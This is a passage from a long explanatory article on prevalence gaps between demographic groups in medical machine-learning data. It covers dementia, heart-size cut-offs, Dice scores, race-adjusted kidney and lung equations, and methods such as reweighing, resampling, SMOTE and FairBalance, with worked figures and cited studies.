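| All, ignoring age | 11% | 33% | 5.5% |

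If a developer reweighted every age band to a prevalence of 11%, the model would learn the risks in the last row. It would assign a 33% risk to both a 70-year-old and a 90-year-old who failed the test, which is nearly twice the correct figure for the 70-year-old and less than half the correct figure for the 90-year-old. It would also rank a 70-year-old who fails far above a 90-year-old who passes, even though the 90-year-old is slightly more likely to have dementia.

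No age band gains from this. If a person's true risk is p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error of the prediction is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the predicted risk is correct. The second is the error added by predicting the wrong risk, and it is zero only if q equals p. Among people who fail the test, ignoring age adds about 0.02 to the error for the youngest band, 0.004 for the middle band and 0.13 for the oldest.

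The errors also affect decisions. Say a clinic refers anyone with a risk of at least 20% to a specialist, which means it accepts up to four unnecessary referrals for each case found. A model that ignores age would refer everyone who fails the test and nobody who passes. Among 1,000 people aged 65 to 74, it would find 31 cases and make 142 unnecessary referrals, or 4.6 per case, which is above the clinic's limit. Among 1,000 people aged 85 and over, it would miss 143 of 358 cases. Referring those who passed as well would find all 143, with 3.8 unnecessary referrals per case, which is within the limit.

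*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) questions the common practice of training models to discard demographic information, noting that a model may need it where disease prevalence differs strongly between groups.

The argument assumes that the developer knows each group's risk fairly precisely. If a dataset contains only 20 people over 85, their observed prevalence could be far from the true one, and borrowing information from other ages may give better predictions. This uncertainty is a reason to collect more data or find a prevalence estimate from another source, but it doesn't justify setting the rates equal.

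### Real gaps with social causes

A gap can be real without being biological. In the Chicago study, 19% of Black participants aged 65 and over had Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 14% of Hispanic and 10% of White participants. The Alzheimer's Association reports that genetic differences don't account for gaps this large. The most likely causes are differences in living conditions, income, and illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease.

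These causes may be unjust, but they have already affected the people who will come to a memory clinic next year, so a model that reflects Black patients' higher risk can still be correct in deployment. A model that assigned them the average risk would underestimate their need for assessment.

As in the diabetes example, diagnoses understate the gap in dementia. Among people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, doctors have diagnosed it in 13.8% of Black, 12.2% of Hispanic and 10.3% of White patients.

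A group can also have a higher prevalence without its members being at higher risk than otherwise similar people. Alzheimer's dementia affects 13% of American women aged 65 and over and 10% of men, but women live longer, and most US studies find no meaningful difference in new cases between women and men of the same age. If a model already uses age, adding sex may improve its predictions little or not at all. Many studies also find that racial differences in dementia risk disappear after adjustment for health and socioeconomic factors. The size of the gap a model should reproduce therefore depends on what other patient information it uses.

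Differences with social causes can change over time. If better treatment of high blood pressure reduced dementia more in the group with the higher rate, a model trained on old records would overstate the remaining gap. Developers need to recheck these differences as conditions change.

### One cut-off for every heart

Real anatomical differences between healthy people can also be mistaken for differences in disease. Doctors often judge heart size on a chest X-ray by the *cardiothoracic ratio*. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać, 2021) defines it as the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest, measured between the inner surfaces of the ribs. The X-rays must pass from back to front, because the opposite direction magnifies the heart. A ratio above 0.5 conventionally indicates *cardiomegaly*, an enlarged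 heart.

Brakohiapa, Botwe and colleagues (2017), in *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter*, measured the cardiothoracic ratio in 1,047 adults in Accra, Ghana. The mean was 50.7% for women aged 41 to 60 and 51% for women over 60 according to the paper's summary, or 50.9% and 51.7% according to its main table. These means are above the usual 50% cutoff for an enlarged heart, while the means for men were between 46% and 48% at every age.

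These people had come for medical examinations required for a job, a course or a visa, and none had a known history of heart disease. But nobody checked their hearts with ultrasound, so some may have had undiagnosed disease. Their average age was 35, so the sample contained relatively few older women.

In a larger study, *Gender and Age Differences in Cardiac Size Parameters of Ghanaian Adults*, three of the same researchers (Brakohiapa, Botwe and Sarkodie, 2021) found slightly lower figures. They examined 2,004 adults without symptoms and excluded anyone with a history of high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Women between 50 and 79 had mean ratios of 49.7% to 49.9%, and men had means of 47.0% to 47.4%. The researchers also excluded everyone with a ratio above 55%, which would lower the averages even if all those people were healthy.

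For people in their sixties, the mean heart width was 13.6 cm in women and 14.2 cm in men, and the mean chest width was 27.4 cm in women and 30.2 cm in men. Women had a higher ratio of heart width to chest width because their chests were about 9% narrower than men's, while their hearts were only about 4% narrower.

Suppose a hospital labels every cardiothoracic ratio above 0.5 as cardiomegaly. If the ratios follow a bell curve with the means and spreads that Brakohiapa and colleagues reported in 2021, about 49% of the women in their sixties would receive the label, compared with 18% of the men. A developer would see a large prevalence gap among people with no known heart disease.

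Equalising prevalence wouldn't correct this. The ratio alone determines the label, so a model that measures the ratio accurately would still classify a woman's heart as enlarged at 0.51, whatever weight her record had. The developer needs a better label, such as a cut-off that depends on sex and age. A direct examination of the heart would be preferable, since Truszkiewicz and colleagues caution that a high ratio doesn't directly indicate poor heart function. They describe a Swiss formula for post-mortem CT scans that combines the ratio with sex, age and body mass index, and that classified about 82% of cases correctly.

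Separate cut-offs carry their own risk, because a value that is common in a group isn't necessarily healthy. Brakohiapa and colleagues cite an autopsy series from Accra in which high blood pressure caused 78% of cases of cardiomegaly. If undiagnosed high blood pressure had raised the average ratio among older women in the first study, a cut-off based on that average would classify some of their disease as normal.

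Pathologists have a similar problem when they weigh hearts after death. *Post‐mortem cardiomegaly descriptor* (Kroll, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,071 US autopsy reports.

| Mean heart weight | With cardiomegaly | Without cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 430 g | 338 g |
| Men | 512 g | 418 g |

The hearts that examiners called enlarged in women weighed about the same as the hearts they did not call enlarged in men. Kroll and colleagues take this to mean that examiners use different cut-offs for men and women. Their regression gives this less support, because sex did not significantly predict the diagnosis once they accounted for heart weight. Examiners seemed to rely on round numbers (350, 400, 450 and 500 g) and rarely seemed to adjust for body size.

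The sample isn't typical either, because all the deaths were related to arrests. Several of the researchers have also had roles at Axon, the company that makes Tasers. The averages are still useful as an illustration. A single cut-off of 425 g would put the average woman with a diagnosis above the line and the average man without one below it, but they differ by only 12 g.

### Organ size and the Dice score

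Anatomy can also distort the measure of a model's performance. In *segmentation*, a model outlines an organ on a scan, and researchers usually compare its outline with an expert's using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both outlines) ÷ (volume in model's outline + volume in expert's outline)

The Dice score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Suppose a model outlines a spherical organ with a radius of 10 mm and draws the boundary 1 mm too far out all the way round. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the score is 2 × 10³ ÷ (10³ + 11³), or 0.858. The same error lowers the score less for larger organs.

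| Organ's radius | Boundary 1 mm too far out | Boundary 3 mm too far out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.858 | 0.626 |
| 20 mm | 0.927 | 0.793 |
| 30 mm | 0.951 | 0.858 |

Women's organs are smaller on average, so a model that makes the same boundary errors in women and men will get a lower Dice score for women. In *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by taking expert outlines of 38 structures in MRI scans of 25 men and 25 women, expanding and shrinking every outline by a fixed distance, and comparing the altered outlines with the originals. They used no segmentation model, so any difference in scores between the sexes could not have come from model bias.

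For structures smaller than 100 cm³, such as the adrenal glands, women's scores were on average 0.03 lower than men's with a 1 mm error and 0.06 lower with a 3 mm error. The differences were 0.01 and 0.02 for medium-sized structures, and close to zero for the lungs and liver. Häntze and colleagues mention an earlier segmentation model that averaged 0.89 for men and 0.87 for women. Organ size alone can produce a gap of 0.02, so this gap isn't good evidence that the model treats women unfairly.

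It doesn't prove that the model is fair, either. A researcher can separate the two explanations by also measuring the distance between the outlines in millimetres, which doesn't depend on organ size in the same way. A version of the Dice score that corrects for volume only reduced the 0.06 difference for small structures to 0.04. Sometimes the ordinary Dice score is the right measure. If a doctor needs the volume of a gland, a 1 mm error changes the result by a larger percentage in a smaller gland, so women will get less accurate measurements even though the model's boundary errors are the same.

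Ferrante and Echeveste point out that the same problem affects comparisons between children and adults, and between hospitals with different scanners. An organ covers fewer pixels in a low-resolution image, so scores may be lower at hospitals with older equipment for that reason alone.

Comparing two models on the same patients avoids the problem, because the organs are then the same size. Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) did this with abdominal CT scans in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*. In one dataset, a model trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys better than a model trained only on women, by 1.25% on the Dice score. They suspect that a training set's range of organ shapes and sizes matters more than its mix of sexes. In their other dataset, men's kidneys varied more in volume than women's, and a model trained only on women did about 6% worse on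 men's kidneys than one trained only on men. Matching the groups' shares in the training data therefore may not help, even when their anatomy really differs.

### When the anatomical explanation is wrong

Some performance gaps that look anatomical have another cause. Chest X-ray models often perform differently for men and women, and researchers had suggested that this was because breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray8. They trained models on all-male, all-female and evenly mixed sets of patients, using one X-ray per patient.

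For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models trained and tested on the NIH images did better on men, even when every training image came from a woman. On CheXpert, the pattern reversed. Breasts obscure the lungs in both collections, so they can't easily explain gaps in opposite directions. Weng and colleagues cut off the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

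Weng and colleagues also tested the pneumothorax models trained on each collection on images from the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, wherever the training images came from. This suggests that something about the NIH data, such as labelling errors or differences in who was scanned, made the men's images easier to classify or the women's harder. They couldn't identify the cause. The cropping experiment doesn't rule out a small effect of breast tissue, because cropping also removes part of the lungs. But a developer who had accepted the anatomical explanation would have stopped looking for faults in the data.

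### Race in kidney and lung equations

The best-known medical mistakes of this kind concern race. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In a 1999 study, Black participants had better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. The researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, and their equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 21%. A widely used 2009 successor raised it by 16%.

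The adjustment could delay treatment. US patients can start accumulating time on the kidney transplant waiting list when their estimated function falls to 20 (in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size). The 2009 equation would raise a Black patient's estimate from 19 to 22, so the patient would not yet qualify. Critics also objected that the evidence about muscle was weak and that race is a social category, so a doctor can't use it to determine how much muscle a particular patient has.

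In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that doesn't include race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the options with directly measured kidney function. These are the median errors.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
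|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term from the old equation made it much less accurate for Black patients. Fitting a new equation spread the error across both groups, but in opposite directions. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, improved accuracy and narrowed the difference between the groups. The US transplant network then told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. By early 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 candidates had received credit for an average of two more years of waiting.

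Doctors assess lung function by comparing the amount of air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many equations for the expected amount also used race and gave lower values for Black patients, who therefore had to lose more lung function before a doctor would diagnose impairment. But the healthy Black people whose measurements set those values may have had smaller lungs partly because of pollution, poor nutrition or poverty. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same equation for patients of all races.

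In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated that switching to the new equations in the US could raise diagnoses of one broad type of impairment by 141% among Black people and lower them by 69% among White people. Yet the old and new equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well. The switch would greatly change who qualifies for disability payments, and could also disqualify some Black patients from certain jobs or from surgery.

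Supporters of using race as a predictor can point to the kidney results, where leaving it out increased the typical error for non-Black patients without reducing it for Black patients. They can also point to prostate cancer, which is nearly 70% more common in Black men than in White men in the US. The American Cancer Society advises doctors to discuss screening with Black men from age 45 and with men at average risk from age 50. Ignoring race here would mean either starting too late for Black men or exposing more White men to unnecessary tests and treatment.

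Opponents reply that race is a poor substitute for the actual causes of disease. It groups people with very different ancestry and living conditions, and it can lead doctors to accept preventable harm as natural. A direct measure such as cystatin C, where available, can replace much of the information that race provided.

The case for using race is stronger when it helps predict a disease that doctors confirm in the same way for everyone, such as prostate cancer diagnosed by biopsy, and when nobody has yet measured the underlying causes well enough to replace race as a predictor. The case is much weaker when race changes the definition of the disease, because later tests against that definition cannot reveal an error in it.

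These old equations also cause label bias. A hospital's records from before 2021 may contain fewer diagnoses of kidney disease among Black patients because the equation raised their estimated kidney function. If the records include the original creatinine values, a developer can recalculate every patient's kidney function with one current equation before measuring the prevalence gap.

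## Computing weights or samples that equalise prevalence

A developer who has concluded that a prevalence gap comes from how people collected the data can remove it with a few lines of arithmetic. The standard method is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They had untrustworthy records in mind, as in their example of several interviewers who visit different hospitals and judge whether patients are anxious. If the interviewer near Eindhoven calls people anxious more readily than the others do, the records will show more anxiety there. A developer who equalises the rates is assuming that the interviewers account for the whole difference.

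### The weight formula

The method sorts the records into cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. Every record in a cell gets the same weight:

w = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of records the cell would hold if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. As Ionescu and colleagues explain, a cell with fewer records than expected under independence gets a weight above 1, and a cell with more gets a weight below 1. Here is the calculation for the 10,000 patients in the running example.

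| Cell | Records | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cases | 800 | 0.8 × 0.12 = 9.6% | 8% | 1.2 | 960 |
| A, non-cases | 7,200 | 0.8 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 72% | 0.978 | 7,040 |
| B, cases | 400 | 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.4% | 4% | 0.6 | 240 |
| B, non-cases | 1,600 | 0.2 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 16% | 1.1 | 1,760 |

Group A now has 960 weighted cases out of 8,000 and group B has 240 out of 2,000, so prevalence is 12% in both. The group sizes and the total of 1,200 cases are unchanged. During training, the program multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight, so underestimating the risk of a case in group A adds twice as much to the total error as making the same mistake on a case in group B.

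The formula works for any number of groups, but Kamiran and Calders use only two and suggest merging the rest. The implementation in the AIF360 software toolkit also takes one set of "privileged" groups and one set of "unprivileged" groups. Merging can hide differences in prevalence between groups. If a developer merges a group with 5% prevalence and an equally large group with 15%, the merged group has 10%, and the weights don't remove the difference between the original two.

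### Dropping, copying and inventing records

For training methods that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample that matches the weighted counts. In the example, a developer would copy 160 of group A's cases and 160 of group B's non-cases, and drop 160 of A's non-cases and 160 of B's cases. A developer can also reach 12% prevalence in both groups by only dropping records (undersampling) or only copying them (oversampling).

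| Method | A, cases | A, non-cases | B, cases | B, non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 800 | 7,200 | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| Weighting, or dropping and copying | 960 | 7,040 | 240 | 1,760 | 10,000 |
| Only dropping | 800 | 5,867 | 218 | 1,600 | 8,485 |
| Only copying | 982 | 7,200 | 400 | 2,933 | 11,515 |

Undersampling discards 1,515 records. Most are from healthy patients in group A, who are plentiful, but 182 are cases from group B, nearly half of that group's total. Aiming for 20% prevalence in both groups would keep every case, but it would discard 4,000 healthy patients from group A, and the predicted risks would need a larger correction afterwards.

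Oversampling discards no records, but 1,333 of group B's 2,933 healthy records are copies. The copies add no information, and a flexible model may memorise patients whose records are repeated. The developer also has to set aside the test data before copying any records, or the same patient can appear in both the training set and the test set.

Two other methods reduced the difference between groups with little loss of accuracy in Kamiran and Calders' own experiments, but both are risky for medical predictions. The first, "massaging", changes labels. In the example, it would relabel 160 healthy patients in group A as cases and 160 cases in group B as healthy, which would introduce 320 errors if the original diagnoses were accurate. Relabelling might correct some of the wrong labels in hiring records where managers turned down qualified women.

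The second, preferential sampling, uses a preliminary model to find borderline records, and copies or drops those first. Suppose that model uses only the shadow on the scan. The borderline cases in group B would be the 160 without the shadow, so the method would drop exactly those. A model trained on the result would learn that nobody in group B without the shadow is ill, when 10.5% of such people are ill in the original records. A preliminary model with more features would do less damage, but choosing records by their features always changes how those features appear to relate to the disease. Dropping records at random within each cell avoids this.

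Developers can also invent records. The best-known technique is SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which dates from 2002. It picks a real record, finds another of the same kind with similar values, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

new record = first record + r × (second record − first record), with r between 0 and 1

If one patient is 70 years old with a resting pulse of 80, the other is 76 with a pulse of 92, and r is 0.5, the synthetic patient is 73 with a pulse of 86. To equalise prevalence at 12%, SMOTE would add 182 synthetic cases to group A and 1,333 synthetic non-cases to group B.

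Synthetic records are not exact copies, but *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) points out that this kind of oversampling adds no information to the dataset and only changes what training emphasises. Interpolation also makes little sense for some data. The midpoint between a smoker and a non-smoker is not a meaningful value, and averaging two chest X-rays produces a blur. A developer who uses SMOTE should run it separately in each cell, since a point halfway between a sick patient and a healthy one has no clear label.

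### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The result is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would estimate an average with the same precision. For the four weights in the example, it is 10,000² ÷ 10,116, or 9,886, so balancing reduces precision about as much as discarding 1% of the records would.

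Small cells are more of a problem. Suppose the dataset also had a group C with 500 patients, only five of them cases, and the developer still aimed for 12%. Each case would get a weight of 12 and each non-case a weight of 0.89. The group's effective sample size would fall from 500 to 225, and everything the model learned about the disease in group C would still come from five people. A wrong diagnosis in one of them would count twelve times. Capping the weights at 5 would limit the effect of such errors, but the group's weighted prevalence would then reach only 5.4%, so it would be better to find more cases.

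How much is lost also depends on what the developer is trying to equalise. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) shows this using 900,000 training records from a bank fraud dataset. A generative model produced the records to resemble a bank's real ones.

| Customers | Fraud | Non-fraud | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 and over | 1,332 | 37,062 | 3.5% |
| Under 50 | 8,594 | 853,012 | 1.0% |

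In one experiment, they cut all four cells to the size of the smallest. This left 5,328 records, 0.6% of the data, and discarded 7,262 of the younger customers' 8,594 frauds. Undersampling could equalise fraud rates alone by dropping only 959 records, although those would be 72% of the older customers' frauds. Weighting could do so without dropping any records, by giving older customers' frauds a weight of 0.32 and all other records weights close to 1.

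### Which rate to aim for

Kamiran and Calders' formula brings every group to the dataset's overall prevalence. It adapts easily to another target, because the weight of a case is the target rate divided by the group's recorded rate (12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 for group A). The weight of a non-case is (1 − target) ÷ (1 − recorded rate). The target can differ between groups.

| Target | A, cases | A, non-cases | B, cases | B, non-cases | Effective sample size |
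|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall prevalence, 12% in both | 1.2 | 0.978 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9,886 |
| Outside estimate, 5% in both | 0.5 | 1.056 | 0.25 | 1.188 | 9,521 |
| Outside estimates, 10% in A and 14% in B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.075 | 9,955 |
| One case per non-case, 50% in both | 5 | 0.556 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 3,945 |

Overall prevalence is a convenient target, but it depends on how many people from each group happened to enter the dataset. With 5,000 patients from each group instead of 8,000 and 2,000, it would be 15%. A developer who has a trustworthy outside figure, as in the second and third rows, has little reason to use anything else. (The third row is the earlier example of a partly real gap. Its weights for group B have the same ratio as the 0.65 and 1 used there, but they keep the group's total at 2,000.) Overall prevalence is a reasonable stopgap when the developer has good evidence that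 the true rates are equal but doesn't know their level, provided someone corrects the predicted probabilities later.

The last target, equal numbers of cases and non-cases in every group, cuts the effective sample size by more than half and produces raw predictions far above anyone's real risk. It is attractive because of how it affects errors.

### FairBalance and its guarantee

In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) aimed for *equalised odds*, meaning that every group has the same false negative and false positive rates. They showed that, under their assumptions, a model trained in the ordinary way can achieve this only if every group has the same weighted prevalence. Kamiran and Calders' weights meet that condition, and setting the shared prevalence at 50% adds a guarantee.

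The reasoning starts from a property of logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the evidence from each feature. When its training finishes, the weighted overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Yu and colleagues assume that they cancel within each group as well. If a group's cases and non-cases have the same total weight, it follows that:

average score of cases + average score of non-cases = 1

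Since the sum is 1 in every group, no group has a higher average score when cases and non-cases are weighted equally. The paper's *average odds difference*, calculated from scores, is therefore zero.

The guarantee does not ensure that the model recognises the disease equally well in both groups. If the average scores are 0.9 for cases and 0.1 for non-cases in group A, and 0.6 and 0.4 in group B, both pairs add up to 1, but the model is far better at recognising the disease in group A. The guarantee also applies only to the training data, and to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

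Yu and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on eight public datasets, splitting each at random 30 times. The table shows medians for the four largest datasets. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups when each group's true and false positive rates are averaged. This time, the rates are calculated from decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Accuracy: no weights | Kamiran–Calders | FairBalance | Gap: no weights | Kamiran–Calders | FairBalance |
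|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Bank marketing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Credit card default | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

In the first three datasets, FairBalance narrowed the gap most, but Kamiran and Calders' weights achieved much of the improvement with almost no loss of accuracy. The guarantee can mean little in practice. In the credit card data, FairBalance reduced the gap in average scores from 0.08 to 0.01, as the theory predicts, but the gap in decisions more than doubled. The AUROC stayed at 0.72, so the model ranked people about as well as before, but the number of people on each side of the fixed threshold changed.

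Yu and colleagues also compared FairBalance with Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic records until all four cells are equally large. In the running example, Fair-SMOTE would bring the total to 28,800 records, and only 400 of group B's 7,200 cases would be real people. The two methods gave similar results, but training on the credit card data took about ten minutes with Fair-SMOTE and less than a second with FairBalance's weights.

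All of this assumes that the labels are correct, which is doubtful for COMPAS. Even with correct labels, a target prevalence of 50% is hard to recommend where people will read the model's output as a risk. It suits a system that makes yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold and where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

### Balancing within age bands

In *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, Liang, Hsieh and Lee object that the usual method accounts only for sensitive attributes. That can matter when one group has more of a disease simply because its members are older. Suppose the disease affects 5% of people under 60 and 30% of people 60 or over, in both groups. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B are 60 or over, prevalence is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, as in the running example.

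| Age | A, as collected | B, as collected | A, after weighting | B, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 5% (320 of 6,400) | 5% (40 of 800) | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| 60 and over | 30% (480 of 1,600) | 30% (360 of 1,200) | 34.5% | 18.9% |
| All | 10% | 20% | 12% | 12% |

The ordinary weights equalise overall prevalence but create a gap between the groups at every age, where there was none before. A model that uses both age and group would wrongly learn that a 70-year-old in group B is little more than half as likely to be ill as a 70-year-old in group A.

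The solution is to apply the formula separately in each age band:

w = P(group | age band) × P(outcome | age band) ÷ P(group, outcome | age band)

Here every weight is 1, because the two groups already have the same rate at each age. If unusual referrals had raised the recorded rate among group B's older patients to 35%, the weights would bring the rate among older patients to 32% in both groups and leave the rate among younger patients unchanged.

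This approach assumes that the link between age and disease is real. In PAPILA, the eye dataset with unusually young healthy volunteers, part of that link was an artefact of how the data were collected, and balancing within age bands would preserve that artefact. Every extra variable also divides the data further. Group B has only 40 cases under 60, and narrower bands or a split by sex would soon leave cells with few people or none, so broad bands are usually the better compromise.

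In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) controlled sex and age at the same time. From 35,884 images of skin lesions, they assembled training sets with chosen proportions of each sex and of five age groups. They did this with linear programming, which finds the best selection that satisfies a list of numerical constraints. They used it to vary the mix of patients, but it could also equalise prevalence. Their models performed best on younger patients whatever the age mix, so a shortage of older patients in the training data can't be the main reason for that difference.

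### Why weights can stop working in neural networks

Weights make some errors count more than others. A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no errors for the weights to multiply.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed how much this can matter. In one test, networks had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender is a strong clue. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. The researchers weighted the photographs so that all four combinations of hair and gender had the same total weight, which made each blond man count about 48 times as much as each man with other hair. They trained networks of increasing size and recorded the error rate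 of the combination each network did worst on.

The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs of blond men, the combination with the highest error rate. The largest networks made no errors on the training photographs but, despite the weights, misclassified more than 60% of new photographs of blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. It can rely on gender and memorise the few exceptions, or rely on the hair itself and memorise every photograph in which the colour is hard to judge. Training seems to favour the solution that requires less memorising, which is to rely on gender when blond men are rare. In the simplest setting, logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate, weighted and unweighted training end at the same boundary.

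Undersampling reduces how much there is to memorise. Cutting all four combinations to the same size left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these misclassified 15.1% of the photographs in the worst combination. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small weighted network trained on all the data.

A year later, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller difference in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They took networks pretrained on large general datasets and fine-tuned them on CelebA and three other benchmarks. Accuracy in the worst combination, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 73.5% without balancing, 78.4% when they sampled rare combinations more often, and 78.8% with undersampling.

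The reweighted networks stayed competitive because Idrissi and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy for the worst combination on separate validation data. This requires knowing the group of every person in the validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst combination's accuracy fell by 17.2 points with reweighting and by 10.4 with undersampling. They recommend trying undersampling first because it is faster and its results stay stable over long training.

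More recent work suggests that developers may need to balance only a small part of the data. In *last-layer retraining*, they train a network normally, freeze all but its final layer, and train a new final layer on held-back data. Earlier studies had reported, puzzlingly, that this helped minority groups even when the held-back data were as unbalanced as the rest. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations, varying the ratio of minority to majority records between 0.05 and 1 separately for the main training data and the held-back data. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-back data were better balanced, so balance explained most of the benefit.

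Giving the rarer hair colour more weight worked very badly when they trained the whole network on CelebA, but retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised the worst combination's accuracy to about the level of the best fully trained network. The final layer is a simple linear model, so training it avoids the instability of weighted training in a full network. With this method, a developer needs group labels only for the held-back records used for retraining. Equal numbers aren't always best, however, because on MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, the worst combination did less well as the ratio approached one to one.

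These studies score a model by its performance on the combination of group and outcome it predicts worst, however rare that combination is. That score is suitable when the model should ignore a clue entirely. It doesn't measure whether the predicted risks would be right in a clinic, so the results can help developers make balancing take effect but not decide whether it is appropriate. A developer who uses weights with a large network should check the training error for each combination. If it is close to zero for all of them, the weights probably no longer have much effect, and undersampling or retraining the last layer is worth trying.

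### Changing the size of a group

Adding more people from a group is a separate intervention that leaves the group's prevalence unchanged. The evidence is mixed on whether a model becomes more accurate for a group when more of the training data comes from it, although developers often assume that it does.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each way of dividing a dataset into two groups, they built 11 equally sized training sets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then fitted a straight line to that group's accuracy against its share. On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rose by 14 percentage points as the group's share went from 0% to 100%.

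For age in the MIMIC chest X-rays, the slope was about zero. The model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. The skin lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included none from that source.

How differently the model's internal features represented the two groups before the final round of training predicted who would benefit from more data better than the usual explanations did. If the features look much the same for both groups, what the model learns from one carries over to the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, but their evidence that the difference in features causes the difference in benefit is preliminary. The usual explanations are that a group is scarce in the training data or that the model starts out performing badly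 on it. Patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the original chest X-ray training data, yet adding more of them brought no improvement. Adding data from groups on which the model started out badly didn't reliably help them either.

Straw and colleagues got opposite results from two small heart datasets. They used SMOTE to add synthetic records of women until the training data had as many women as men, then trained each model 100 times.

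| | Heart failure, original | Heart failure, balanced | Coronary disease, original | Coronary disease, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 76.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| False negative rate, women | 36.0% | 85.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| False negative rate, men | 28.5% | 67.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

The heart failure data had no prevalence gap, since 32% of both the women and the men died, but balancing by sex made the model miss most of the deaths in both sexes. Straw and colleagues suggest that the signs of risk differ between women and men, so mixing them more evenly gave the model conflicting evidence. The synthetic records may also have contributed, because the dataset covers 299 patients, only 34 of them women who died, which is very little to interpolate from. Balancing by sex alone also doesn't control how many of the synthetic women die.

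## When balancing stops a model from using group membership as a shortcut

A classifier relies on group membership if that reduces its errors on the training data, and balancing can remove this advantage. In the running example, patients whose scans showed the shadow had a risk of 31% in group A and 50% in group B. With the weights that bring both groups to a prevalence of 12%, group A has 576 weighted cases and 1,056 weighted non-cases with the shadow, and group B has 144 and 264. The risk is now 35% in both groups, so a model trained on these weighted records gains nothing by inferring the patient's group from the scan.

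The calculation gives such a neat result because the shadow is equally common in both groups among cases, and also equally common in both groups among non-cases. Schrouff and colleagues studied what balancing does when the data don't meet these conditions.

### What balancing changes and what it leaves alone

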